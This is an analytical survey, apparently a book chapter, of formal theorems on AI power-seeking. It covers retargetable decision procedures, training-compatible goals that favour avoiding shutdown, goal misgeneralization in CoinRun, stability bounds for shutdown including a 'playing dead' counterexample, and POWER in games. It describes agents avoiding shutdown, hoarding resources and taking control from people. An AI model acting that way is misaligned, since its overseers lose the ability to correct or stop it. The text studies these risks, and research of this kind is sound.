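In the Pac-Man example with three endings, going right is best for four of the six possible assignments of the utilities 10, 5 and 0. If Pac-Man instead always brings about the worst ending, he dies only when death has utility 0, which happens in two of the six assignments, so he still survives in four. The argument works because swapping the utilities of death and a fruit moves his choice from one to the other, whether or not the choice is a good one. A decision procedure with this property is called retargetable.

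### Counting with several permutations

The general definition involves two sets of outcomes, A and B, and a parameter θ (theta), which can be anything about the decision procedure that we can vary. It might be a utility function, the weights in a score, or just a number. Let f(A | θ) be the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in A when the parameter is θ. The procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if a single permutation φ works for every θ:

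if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(B | φθ) > f(A | φθ)

A permutation sends different settings to different settings, so every orbit has at least as many settings that favor B as settings that favor A. The permutation no longer has to consist of swaps, because the definition puts its condition directly on the agent's decisions. The misleading rotation on the three-room map fails this condition, since it turns some goals that favor going east into other goals that favor going east.

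A procedure is n-fold retargetable if, for every orbit, we can find n permutations that meet three conditions:

- Each permutation turns every setting that favors A into one that favors B.
- The new settings all belong to the set of parameters we are considering.
- Different permutations never produce the same setting, even from different starting points.

By Theorem 3.6, at least n times as many settings in each orbit then favor B as favor A. Suppose k settings favor A. The first permutation turns them into k different settings that favor B. The second turns the original k into another k that favor B, none of which the first produced, and so on. Together, the n permutations produce nk settings that favor B. So at least n/(n + 1) of the untied settings favor B, which is half for n = 1 and three quarters for n = 3.

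In one of the paper's examples, the parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6, and Pac-Man dies if it is 1 and survives otherwise. Swapping 1 with each of the other numbers gives n = 5, and Pac-Man does survive in five of the six settings. The parameter here is just a number, such as the position of a dial, rather than a goal.

The third condition prevents double counting. Suppose the parameter assigns the numbers 1, 2 and 3 to the ghost, the cherry and the apple, so that 1-3-2 gives the ghost 1, the cherry 3 and the apple 2. Pac-Man dies under 1-3-2, 2-1-3 and 3-2-1, and survives under 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Swapping the ghost's number with either the cherry's or the apple's always turns a fatal order into a safe one. The two swaps produce every safe order twice, so there are only as many safe orders as fatal ones, not twice as many.

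Turner and colleagues had left open whether extra copies of the smaller set guarantee a larger share of the orbit. Theorem 3.6 shows that they do, and the earlier n/(n + 1) rule for average-optimal survival is a special case of this theorem.

The guarantee depends on how many whole copies of the set of shutdown states fit among the other states where the agent can stay. With two shutdown states and three others, only one copy fits, so the guarantee is one half, even though survival is optimal for three fifths of any orbit in which the rewards all differ. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the ratio of 3 to 2 holds more generally.

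Being favored by most settings is also not the same as ranking higher. Suppose a rule has three settings, which permutations turn into one another, and chooses among X, Y and Z with these probabilities:

| Setting | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 |
| 2 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 3/6 |
| 3 | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |

X is more likely than Y in two of the three settings, Y is more likely than Z in two, and Z is more likely than X in two. The relation is therefore cyclic, as majority preferences can be.

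### Choosing a first move

Several decision rules can be compared in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game about exploring a temple full of traps and treasure. The player has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Here A contains only down, B contains the other four, and the parameter gives each action a reward.

| Rule | What happens if down swaps rewards with another action | Retargetable from down to the rest? |
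|---|---|---|
| Choose the best action | If down was best, the other action now is | Yes, 4-fold |
| Choose at random | Nothing, but no setting favored down | Yes, trivially |
| Learn by trial and error | If down was best, the learner usually settles on the other action | Yes, 4-fold, with enough exploration |
| Always go down | Nothing | No |

The trial-and-error rule is a bandit algorithm, named after slot machines. At each trial, it usually takes the action that has looked best so far, but with probability ε (epsilon) it tries another one. After 100 trials, it settles on the action with the highest estimated reward. Turner and Tadepalli prove that it settles on the best action with probability at least

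1 − (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰

This is about 92% for ε = 0.1, so changing which action is best nearly always changes what the algorithm learns. For ε = 0.01, the bound is only 22%. The proof that the learner is 4-fold retargetable treats this probability as close to 1, which in effect assumes that ε isn't too small.

The random rule qualifies because the definition places a requirement only on settings that favor A, and here there are none. By the same reasoning, a rule that always jumps is retargetable from down to the other actions, although no change to the rewards can affect it. A rule can therefore be "retargetable" in the technical sense even when we can't steer the agent. In these cases the theorem is true but uninformative, since the rule favors B under every setting.

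The conclusion also depends on whether the parameter rewards actions or outcomes. Suppose the player will die unless the first move is down. Rules retargetable over actions tend to choose one of the other four moves and die, while those retargetable over final outcomes tend to go down, because survival leads to more outcomes.

### Agents that don't aim for the best

Agents that optimize less hard can have the same tendency. Turner and Tadepalli prove that it holds for any decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. If B contains n copies of A, and swapping A with any of those copies leaves the full set of options unchanged, such a rule favors B for at least n times as many utility functions as it favors A. The result covers agents that choose the worst option, agents that sample a few options and take the best, and agents that are exponentially more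 likely to choose options with higher utility.

It also covers satisficers, which the paper defines as agents that pick at random among all options whose expected utility reaches some threshold. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as a safer alternative to a maximizer, ranks options by utility and samples from the top part of a base distribution over them, such as the top half. The proof for quantilizers requires the base distribution to be uniform.

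The table gives the probability that Pac-Man dies under various rules, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0. Each column covers two of the six orders.

| Rule | Death has utility 10 | Death has utility 5 | Death has utility 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best ending | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Satisficer with threshold 3 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Quantilizer, top half, uniform base | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Choose at random | 33% | 33% | 33% |
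| Satisficer that checks death first | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Quantilizer, top half, base with 80% on death | 100% | 80% | 60% |

In each of the first four rows, the probability of death averages one third. These rules don't depend on what the endings are called, so over a whole orbit they produce each of the three endings, including death, equally often.

For the satisficer with threshold 3, two orders favor survival and four are ties. The paper's caption says two thirds of the orders strictly favor survival under this rule, but its numbers give one third. The theorem still holds because no order favors death.

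With more outcomes, a satisficer can favor survival more consistently than a maximizer. Suppose there are 99 ways to survive and one way to die, all with different utilities, and ten of the hundred outcomes are good enough. Even if death is one of the ten, the satisficer picks it only one time in ten, so survival is more likely than death however the utilities are assigned to the outcomes. A maximizer would choose death in the one percent of assignments that give death the highest utility.

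The theorem doesn't apply to the decision-makers in the last two rows. A satisficer that first checks whether death is good enough, and stops searching if it is, dies in four of the six orders. A quantilizer whose base distribution mostly puts Pac-Man in the ghost's path favors death in all six. Both have a bias toward death that permuting the utilities doesn't remove. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that their result for quantilizers extends to base distributions that make every option in B at least as likely as every option in A. Even if they are right, the result wouldn't cover the most attractive use of a quantilizer, which is to start from a base distribution that already favors safe behavior.

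### Leaving the first room

The agents so far have chosen among known options, but a reinforcement learning program gradually adjusts its policy in response to the rewards it receives. In this case, the decision procedure is the whole training process, and f(A | θ) is the probability that training with reward function θ produces a policy that ends up in A. Retargetability is a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the policies it produces.

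Turner and Tadepalli examine whether an agent leaves the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. They start with a rule that always reaches the highest-reward screen available at step 1,000, where each screen can be given any reward. If there are at least n times as many screens reachable only by leaving the first room as there are other reachable screens, for a whole number n, then the rule leaves the room for at least n times as many reward functions as it stays. An agent might also leave and return to end on a first-room screen, but that only adds to the cases of leaving. The paper proves this part but assumes, without counting the screens, that leaving makes far more of them reachable through different scores, inventories and rooms.

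An agent that picks a final screen at random and then goes there also tends to leave, but reaching the chosen screen takes skill. The paper compares this to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random.

A second proof uses a more realistic reward, with one weight for each kind of item the agent holds at the end: keys, swords, torches and amulets. An agent that stays can end up with a key or nothing, while one that leaves can end up with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. Swapping the key's weight with each of the other three gives n = 3, so an agent that always achieves the highest reward leaves for at least three quarters of the weightings without ties.

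Both proofs assume an agent that can reach whatever scores best. The argument for actual learning algorithms is less formal. DQN, a 2015 algorithm that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action, scored zero on this game in published tests. Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never got the first key, which it needs to leave the room. It therefore can't reach any of the items that earn reward, and it receives zero reward throughout training whatever the reward weights are. Because changing these weights can't change what it learns, DQN isn't retargetable out of the first room.

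They then imagine a better algorithm that can explore three more rooms and find a sword. Suppose the weights are positive and all different, and the algorithm reliably learns to get whichever item is worth more. If the trained agent stays with the key, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping those two weights should make the agent go for the sword instead. The algorithm is therefore simply retargetable.

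The swap is unnecessary if the agent can also finish with both items, which the paper lists as a possibility. Under any positive weights, both items together are worth more than the key alone, so an agent that could always find the best result would leave. The argument also has to exclude the case where all weights are zero, because permuting four zeros changes nothing and an agent with no reward to learn from would probably stay where it is.

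Finally, Turner and Tadepalli consider Go-Explore, an algorithm that solved the game by returning to places it had already reached and exploring from there. They expect it to be even more retargetable because it can discover more combinations of items, but they didn't train it with different weights to check.

### From capable training to power-seeking

Turner and Tadepalli argue more broadly from this comparison that people want training methods that work for many tasks, since a method that could produce only room cleaners would be less useful than one that could also produce cooks. In his thesis, Turner also says that useful training processes are often retargetable. As methods improve, they should become able to steer agents toward more kinds of outcomes, including those that require power, and most reward settings would then produce agents that seek power. On this account, reinforcement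 learning agents in 2022 posed no such danger because they couldn't learn to resist shutdown, even where resisting would have been optimal.

A small model supports part of this reasoning. Suppose there are ten outcomes, one of which is shutdown, and the reward function gives a reward of 1 to only one of them. If the rewarded outcome is shutdown, training always produces an agent that shuts down. If the rewarded outcome is one of the other nine, training produces an agent that reaches it with probability s and otherwise shuts down.

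| Chance s of learning to reach a rewarded outcome other than shutdown | Settings that favor survival | Average probability of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 of 10 | 36% |
| 0.6 | 9 of 10 | 54% |

Better training makes the agent survive more often and makes the process 9-fold retargetable. But as s passes one half, the number of settings that favor survival jumps from zero to nine, while the agent's average behavior changes much less.

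The model also depends on what happens when training fails. If an agent that hasn't learned anything useful just keeps running, even the worst training process counts as retargetable toward survival, like the rule that always jumps. A very capable system that learned by imitating people, meanwhile, might not be retargetable through its reward function, because it has none to permute. More capable training therefore isn't always more retargetable. The inference is strongest for methods that initially can't reach distant outcomes and that designers improve so that rewards can direct agents to those outcomes.

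To infer power-seeking from retargetability, one must also assume that the larger set of outcomes is the one that requires power. Thorstad criticizes the 2021 theorem, but his Dreamland example applies here too. If shutdown leads to a large network of harmless states, a highly retargetable agent will tend to enter that network.

Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that reward may not become the trained agent's goal. Reward changes the neural network during training, and the network may behave differently in new situations. Their theorem requires only that permuting the rewards changes the agent's behavior in the required way, not that the agent pursues reward. For advanced agents, they speculate that different rewards would instill different internal goals, much as changing someone's reward circuitry would change their priorities. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*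 applies Theorem 3.6 to goals consistent with training.

Even if all these steps hold, "tend" refers to the share of parameter settings. As *The Veto Variable* points out, the result describes orbits of objectives and establishes nothing about any fixed agent. If the agent in Montezuma's Revenge can finish with only one item, three quarters of the ways of assigning four different positive weights send it out of the first room. But a designer who wants it to stay can give the key the highest weight.

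## Learned goals and stability in new situations

A designer can reward exactly the right thing and still get an agent that pursues something else, because different goals can lead to the same behavior in training. The theorems so far count reward functions whether or not an agent might learn them. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of DeepMind count only the goals that fit the agent's behavior in training, using a video game as their main example.

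### A coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. When they tested it on levels with the coin in a random place, it still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, but in the training levels "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behavior.

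This is goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so a fair test needs a baseline. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean the standard agent was better at staying alive.

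Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more reliably if the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

In another of the 2021 experiments, the agent learned to value a resource. It earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, but twice as many keys as chests in the test. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them and the rest had no other use. It hoarded a means to its intended goal only because doing so had helped it earn reward in training.

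### Which goals fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar divide the states into those the agent visited in training and those it didn't. They represent a goal as a reward function over states. A goal is training-compatible if the trained agent's action in every visited state is the best one for that goal. They assume the agent learns one of the training-compatible goals at random, with each equally likely.

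The paper's CoinRun example gives two kinds of compatible goal, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. But the definition allows many more, and the theorem depends on this freedom. For example, a goal that rewards reaching the coin in training levels and running into the left wall in all other levels is also compatible, because the agent never visited the other levels during training.

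Suppose the trained agent arrives in an unfamiliar state where it can either shut down or enter one of nine rooms and stay there forever. The rooms are recurrent states, meaning that the agent can keep returning to them. It visited neither the rooms nor the shutdown state, Off, in training. All rewards are zero or more. The agent receives the reward for Off only once, but it receives a room's reward at every step it spends there.

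At a discount rate of 0.9, staying in a room forever is worth ten times as much as receiving its reward once. If Off has reward 0.8 and one of the rooms has reward 0.05, shutting down is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and staying in that room is worth 0.9 × 10 × 0.05 = 0.45. If we swap the two rewards, shutting down is worth 0.045 and staying in the room is worth 7.2.

The general proof works the same way. Let V be the discounted number of visits the agent can make to a room, which is 10 in this example. If shutdown is optimal, R(Off) is at least V × R(Room), so when V is greater than 1, Off has the higher reward. It follows that

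V × R(Off) > R(Off) > R(Room)

After the swap, the room is worth the left-hand side and shutdown the right-hand side, apart from a discount factor they share. Shutdown is therefore no longer optimal. (The proof overlooks the case where every reward within reach is zero and the agent is indifferent.)

Each of the nine rooms gives a different swap, which moves Off's reward to that room. Since Off had a higher reward than any of the rooms, each swap produces a different goal. Theorem 3.6, the result about retargetable decision procedures, then implies that the agent avoids shutdown under at least nine tenths of the untied goals in each orbit. With n such rooms, the share is at least n/(n + 1).

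A room counts toward n only if V is greater than 1. A room one step away meets this condition at every discount rate. For a room at the end of a ten-step corridor, V is γ¹⁰/(1 − γ), which exceeds 1 only when γ is above about 0.84. As the agent becomes more farsighted, rooms farther away count toward n, so the guaranteed share rises.

### A door out of the training area

The proof also requires the swapped goals to be training-compatible. Krakovna and Kramar argue that they are, because the swaps change rewards only in states the agent never visited. But those rewards can still affect which action is best in training. The paper assumes that the agent can't get from the new state to any training state, but it doesn't rule out that the agent could have reached the new state from a training state by an action it never took.

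Suppose the agent spent its training in a room called Home, where it always chose to stay. It could have gone through a one-way door into a Hall, and from there either to Off or to a Den where it could stay forever. Let γ be 0.9, and assign the rewards 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 to the four states. Four of the twelve possible assignments are:

| Home | Hall | Off | Den | Best choice in the Hall | Is staying at Home best? |
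|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | shutdown | yes |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | shutdown | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | survival | yes |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | survival | no |

Swapping the rewards of Off and the Den turns the second row into the fourth. Staying at Home is then worth 5, but leaving for the Den is worth 8.6, so the swapped goal no longer fits the agent's behavior in training. Of the other eight assignments, two are compatible but make the agent indifferent in the Hall, and six are incompatible. So two compatible goals favor shutdown and only one favors survival, which is the opposite of the majority the paper claims, even though this environment meets all its stated assumptions.

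The theorem therefore also requires that the swaps not change the best action in any training state. This holds whenever no action leads from a training state to an untrained one. CoinRun satisfies this second condition because the coin's position is fixed for the whole level and the agent cannot move from a training level to a test level. A robot that could have walked out of its training room but never did would not satisfy it.

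The paper's assumption about routes is stricter than necessary. If the agent had already visited some of the nine rooms, the swaps with the others would still work, but n would be smaller. It matters more that Off is unfamiliar. If the designers had shut the agent down during training and it had ended up in the same terminal state, they would have evidence about that state's value under its goal, and the swap might no longer be allowed.

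### What shutdown pays

If Off gives its reward at every step, as it did on the earlier maps, the swap still works for a room one step away, because the agent would collect rewards at the same steps in either place. The swap can fail for a room behind a corridor. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the rewards are 0 in the corridor, 0.5 in Off and 0.48 in the room. Shutdown is then worth 4.5 and the room about 3.9. After the swap, shutdown is worth 4.32 and the room 4.05, so shutdown is still better.

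Giving the reward for Off only once also makes shutdown optimal for far fewer reward functions. With nine adjacent rooms, γ = 0.9 and independent uniform rewards between 0 and 1, shutdown is optimal only if its reward is at least ten times that of the best room, which happens for one reward function in ten billion. If the agent receives the reward for Off at every step, shutdown is optimal for one in ten.

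The requirement that rewards are never negative matters just as much. If all rewards lie between −1 and −0.2, shutting down yields a total of at least −1 and staying in a room yields at most −2, so every such goal favors shutdown and no swap changes that. Designers do use negative rewards. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) give their agents a reward of −0.1 for each step through a maze and add a reward of 1 at the end.

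### Whether agents learn goals

The CoinRun agent had an "actor", which chose its moves, and a "critic", which estimated how much reward was still to come. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere and that a visible coin made no clear difference. When they made the wall at the end passable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, so it's hard to identify one goal inside the network.

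The theorem may not require the network to represent a reward function, however. In an online discussion of the 2023 paper, one participant pointed out that a policy can be optimal for a reward function that no part of the network represents. The assumption then concerns only what the agent does, and Brown and Young provide some evidence for it. They trained 108 agents to fetch objects of a particular shape and color. Some learned to fetch one object, and others were then retrained on a second. They placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, to see which it reached first.

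They used some of each agent's choices to score the objects, then checked whether the scores predicted its other choices. In about 90% of pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Nothing in training required the agents to rank unfamiliar objects consistently, but they mostly did.

### Whether the goal is a random draw

The same experiment counts against the assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely. The agents favored objects that resembled the ones they had trained on, and shape usually mattered more than color. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change the result. Brown and Young could predict much of this from an agent's training history. How much each feature matters may depend on the setting, since an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to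 find yellow lines chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

Turner made a related objection in the online discussion, using the example of an agent trained to find cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. For most goals compatible with this training, the agent would neither head for that corner nor reliably look for cheese in new mazes. The real agent tended to go to the corner and look for cheese there, as Turner had predicted by asking what the training had reinforced. Drawing uniformly from the compatible goals gave this outcome almost no probability, so he thought it was a poor basis for predictions about shutdown.

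Krakovna agreed that compatibility with training doesn't generally predict how a network will behave in new situations, but said the paper made a narrower claim, that one can still predict a tendency to seek power. She added that the paper was about standard reinforcement learning, not language models, and that goals correlated with past rewards would probably encourage some power-seeking too. Turner accepted that the conclusion followed from the assumptions and still considered power-seeking reasonably likely, but he didn't think these assumptions were a good reason to expect it.

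Krakovna's narrower claim holds if each goal favoring shutdown is no more likely than each of its swapped versions, even if goals aren't drawn uniformly from the whole set. If a goal favoring shutdown is w times as likely as each swapped version, the guaranteed share of agents that avoid shutdown falls from n/(n + 1) to n/(n + w). With nine rooms (n = 9), this share is 90% for w = 1, 50% for w = 9 and 10% for w = 81. Designers who train an agent to accept shutdown are trying to make w large, and the theorem doesn't help estimate how well they will succeed.

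Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the uniform assumption is implausible for today's leading systems. He imagines someone who finds an unattended pet albino snake and could steal it, kill it, use it to scare children or walk away. Having several bad options hardly reduces the chance that a decent person walks away, even if they have never seen an albino snake. But the uniform assumption implies that an agent trained not to steal garden snakes has learned nothing about albino ones, and that each extra option makes it less likely to walk away. Thorstad replies that networks learn to represent features such as theft and apply them to new cases, and that they might similarly learn that they should honor shutdown requests.

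The CoinRun results support him on this point. If we treat every level as a separate set of states, training on a few levels with randomly placed coins does not constrain the goal in a new level. A uniform draw therefore predicts no improvement in new levels, but the agents improved greatly there. This suggests that the network can respond to formally new states much as it does to states from training.

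Thorstad also notes that "equally likely" needs a more careful definition when there are infinitely many reward functions, and suggests limiting rewards to a finite set of values. He accepts that current training may include too few shutdown requests and that adding more could make systems safer, but the theorem doesn't support this claim about what training contains.

In his paper on instrumental convergence, Thorstad argues that misgeneralization becomes rarer and less severe as systems become more capable and see more environments. He asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys and ignore chests, and it explained why that would be a mistake. This shows that the model understood the game's objective, but it does not show what the model would do after being trained to play. He is right, however, that many of the known examples of misgeneralization come from very simple systems.

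In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove two theorems about how rare a situation can be in training before the agent may mishandle it. They distinguish levels where pursuing an unintended goal still leads to good behavior from levels where it can lead to bad behavior. Suppose total rewards lie between 0 and 1, only 1% of training levels can produce bad behavior in this way, and training stops once the agent is within 0.02 of the best possible average reward. An agent that always pursues the unintended goal loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may stop with such an agent. If 90% of levels after deployment can produce bad behavior, and pursuing the unintended goal can reduce the total reward by more than 0.5 in each, some agent of this kind loses more than 0.45 on average.

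The second theorem concerns training in which an adversary picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. If the agent ends up within 0.02 of the optimum for this kind of training, it loses at most 0.02 on any mix of levels. In grid worlds, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that existing methods of this type were more robust than standard training but still failed in some cases. The guarantee holds only if the designers can train on the revealing levels and the reward is correct there. Neither theorem assumes a random draw, so the first shows that misgeneralization is possible but not how probable it is.

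### Small changes to a safe setting

The 2023 theorem covers situations that training gives us no information about. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, ask whether an agent that shuts down in one setting will also do so in a similar one. They choose a set of "safe states" that the agent can't leave once it enters. These might be ordinary shutdown states, or they might have extra requirements, such as that the agent shut down within five minutes without having created other agents elsewhere.

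Their first result is about policies that are close to optimal for a known reward function. A setting counts as safe if, from any starting state, every such policy reaches a safe state within some number of steps, N, on average. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for each step in a workshop and 0 once it is shut down. At γ = 0.9, a policy that stays on with probability p at each step has a value of −1/(1 − 0.9p), and the best possible value is −1. Only policies with p below about 0.37 come within 0.5 of the best value, and they shut down after fewer than 1.6 steps on average.

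To measure how similar two settings are, Gunter and colleagues use a bisimulation metric. It treats two states as close if the same actions bring similar rewards and lead to similar states. The distance d between two states is the largest value, over all actions, of

c₁ × (difference in reward) + c₂ × (cost of turning one set of next-state probabilities into the other)

The weights c₁ and c₂ add up to 1. The definition refers to itself because it counts moving probability from one state to another as the amount moved times the distance between those states, but it still has a solution. For example, suppose c₁ is 0.1, c₂ is 0.9, and two states that the agent can never leave have rewards 0.5 and 0.6. The distance d between them satisfies d = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9d, so d = 0.1. If one state splits into two that behave identically, their distance is 0, however different they look.

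The distance between two settings is the largest distance from any state in either setting to its closest match in the other. The theorem states that for every safe setting there is some positive δ with the following property. If a new setting is within δ of the safe one, and its safe states are more than √δ away from all its other states, then near-optimal policies in the new setting reach a safe state within N + 1 steps on average. "Near-optimal" has to be twice as strict in the new setting as in the original.

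The proof depends on the gap around the safe states. Moving probability across a wide gap adds a lot to the distance between two settings, so they can be close only if the agent's chances of shutting down are also close. The average time to shutdown then changes only slightly. However, δ depends on the original setting and may be too small to be useful.

### Playing dead

The theorem is false without the gap. Gunter and colleagues give a counterexample with a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown, but where the agent can take an action that earns a tiny reward, δ, and has a probability δ of returning it to activity. They redirect every route to the real shutdown state so that it leads to this one. If δ is 0.001 and γ is 0.9, an agent taking this action stays inactive for 1,000 steps on average, and the two states are less than 0.01 apart. Making δ smaller brings the states as close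 as we like, but with the routes redirected, near-optimal policies never shut down. The example resembles the behavior of digital organisms that played dead in evolution experiments.

The result depends largely on the redirected routes. Once they all lead to the imitation, no policy can reach real shutdown, whatever its goal. If the agent could still choose between the two, the imitation would bring it only a tiny advantage, and some near-optimal policies would choose real shutdown. The example is therefore more about how a similarity measure can fail to reflect the loss of the off switch than about agents learning to deceive.

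A small change can also make a dangerous setting count as safe. If every action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing shutdown, the agent will shut down within a million steps on average. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't an adequate safety measure. Their definition also allows an agent to resist shutdown for a while, as long as it eventually shuts down.

### Policies meant to resemble language models

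The second result requires no reward function. It treats a language model as a fixed policy whose actions are tokens, the pieces of text it produces. Each state contains an embedding, the list of numbers that represents the input inside the network, along with facts about the world that the model has no access to. The key assumption is that a small change in the embedding causes only a limited change in the probabilities of the next token.

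Safety now means the probability of eventually reaching a safe state. The distance between two settings combines how far the embeddings have moved with how much the transition probabilities have changed. Gunter and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, the loss of safety per unit of distance is less than

1/(1 − λ) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × (number of safe states)

Here λ, which is below 1, measures how slowly the agent leaves the states from which it could still shut down. It is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities among those states.

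Suppose there is one active state and one possible action, and at each step the agent shuts down with probability 0.1 and otherwise continues. Then λ is 0.9, and the theorem limits the loss of safety to 10 × 11 = 110 times the distance. If a change sends the agent into a permanent trap with probability 0.001 at each step, reducing its chance of continuing from 0.9 to 0.899, the distance is 0.002 and the limit is 22 percentage points. The actual loss is about one point, because the agent still eventually shuts down with probability 0.1/0.101, or about 0.99.

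This result doesn't need a gap around the safe states, because the distance counts all the probability that moves, even between nearly identical states. Redirecting every route from shutdown to an imitation of it is therefore a large change. But the limit can become useless in realistic cases, because the distance multiplies the movement of the embeddings by the total number of states, which is enormous for a language model.

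Gunter and colleagues also warn that a more capable model may notice the difference between a test and real use, which would move the two sets of embeddings further apart and weaken the guarantee. Developers could at least measure this movement.

### How the two papers fit together

The two papers are consistent. The 2023 theorem predicts that most compatible goals will lead an agent to avoid shutdown in a situation unconnected to its training. The 2024 theorems assume an agent that already shuts down and bound how much a small change can affect that behavior. Many situations an agent meets after deployment probably lie between these extremes, where the change is too large for the 2024 bounds to be useful but the situation is still familiar enough to make a uniform draw implausible.

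The result for near-optimal policies also doesn't solve goal misgeneralization, as Gunter and colleagues say. Using it requires knowing which reward function the agent is optimizing. If we know only that the agent's goal fits its behavior in training, we can't check whether every near-optimal policy for that goal shuts down. The result for fixed policies avoids this problem because it depends only on what the agent does.

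Stable behavior is desirable only when the right behavior stays the same. The CoinRun agent failed because it kept running to the right even after the coin moved. Shutdown is an easier case. If the agent should shut down in both the old and new settings, designers want its behavior to carry over.

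## When one agent's power reduces another's

The theorems so far involve only one decision-maker. When the robot on the four-state map avoids Off, it doesn't reduce anyone else's power, because it is the only agent on the map. A modeler can include people as part of the environment, just as they would doors or weather, but POWER will still measure only what the robot can achieve.

Turner expects agents with badly specified objectives to take resources from people, but his theorems don't show that they will.

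### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner's informal argument for this step starts from attainable utility, which is how well an agent could achieve a particular goal from its present position. POWER is an average of attainable utility over many goals. Suppose one group builds a settlement, and another group seizes it, fortifies it and hires guards. The new owners can farm the land, trade its produce or give the settlement back. The builders can do almost none of this. They might still get what they want, but only if the new owners let them.

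Turner calls an event a catastrophe for someone if it destroys their ability to get what they want. By this definition, almost any event is a catastrophe for some possible agent. For example, tying a shoelace is a catastrophe for an agent that values only worlds where nobody has ever tied one. Turner argues that human goals are harder to ruin, because people value many things in many places and can usually make up for a loss as long as they have energy, time and resources. Most events that would ruin our prospects, such as an asteroid strike, would also ruin the prospects of agents with quite different goals.

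The catastrophic convergence conjecture holds that unaligned goals tend to have optimal policies that cause catastrophe, and that they do so because of incentives to seek power. The reasoning rests on two claims:

- As long as people keep control over the future, their long-run prospects remain reasonably good.
- Realistically, an agent has a reason to take that control only if this gives it more power to pursue its own goal.

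If both are right, an agent whose goal gives it no incentive to gain power has no reason to take control from people, and people who keep control can repair other damage. Such a goal would not cause catastrophe by default, even if its designers didn't want it. Turner allows for exceptions. An agent that values hurting people would cause a catastrophe for its own sake, and an AI that mismanages a power grid might start a nuclear war by accident. The accident shows a weakness in the argument, because people can lose control as a side effect of what an agent does for other reasons.

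Gaining power also doesn't always take it from others. Learning to read, for example, lets a person do more without limiting anyone else. Turner expects conflict only after a certain point, when agents want the same things. Two agents that are each rewarded for drinking coffee may have reward functions that are written the same way, but each wants the coffee for itself. Whether agents reach that point depends on what they want and what the world contains, so a proof about such conflict needs a model with at least two agents.

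### POWER in games

Jacob Stavrianos, working with Turner, extended POWER to games. Each player has a goal drawn at random. All players choose their actions at the same time, and each player's reward depends on its own goal and on everyone's actions. To find a player's POWER, hold the other players' strategies fixed, find the best the player could do for each goal, and average:

POWER(i, σ) = average over i's goals of (the highest expected reward i can get, given the other players' strategies in σ)

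A player's POWER therefore depends on what the other players do, not on what the player actually does. It is highest when the others do whatever the player wants and lowest when they sabotage the player.

A game is constant-sum if the players' rewards always add up to the same total, c. Stavrianos proves that in such a game, the players' POWERs add up to at least c, because each player's POWER is at least its average reward, and the average rewards add up to c. A player's POWER equals its average reward only if the player is already doing the best it can, so the POWERs add up to exactly c only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing strategy alone.

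Suppose Ann and Ben compete for a prize worth 1, and each can walk or run. If only one of them runs, the runner takes the prize. Otherwise they split it. Each has only one possible goal, so we don't need to average over goals.

| What they do | Ann's POWER | Ben's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both walk | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ann runs, Ben walks | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Both run | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

When both walk, each could win the whole prize by running, so each has a POWER of 1 and the total is 2, even though there is only one prize. If Ann starts running, her POWER stays at 1, but Ben can now get at most half. Once both run, neither can do better by changing only their own choice. From then on, one player can gain POWER only if the other loses the same amount. If Ann gets a bicycle and always wins when she rides it, her POWER rises to 1 and Ben's falls to 0.

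Stavrianos concludes that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them. Total power is therefore highest when everyone plays badly, which one reader found odd. This happens because POWER counts each player's chance to exploit the other's mistake, even though they can't both succeed.

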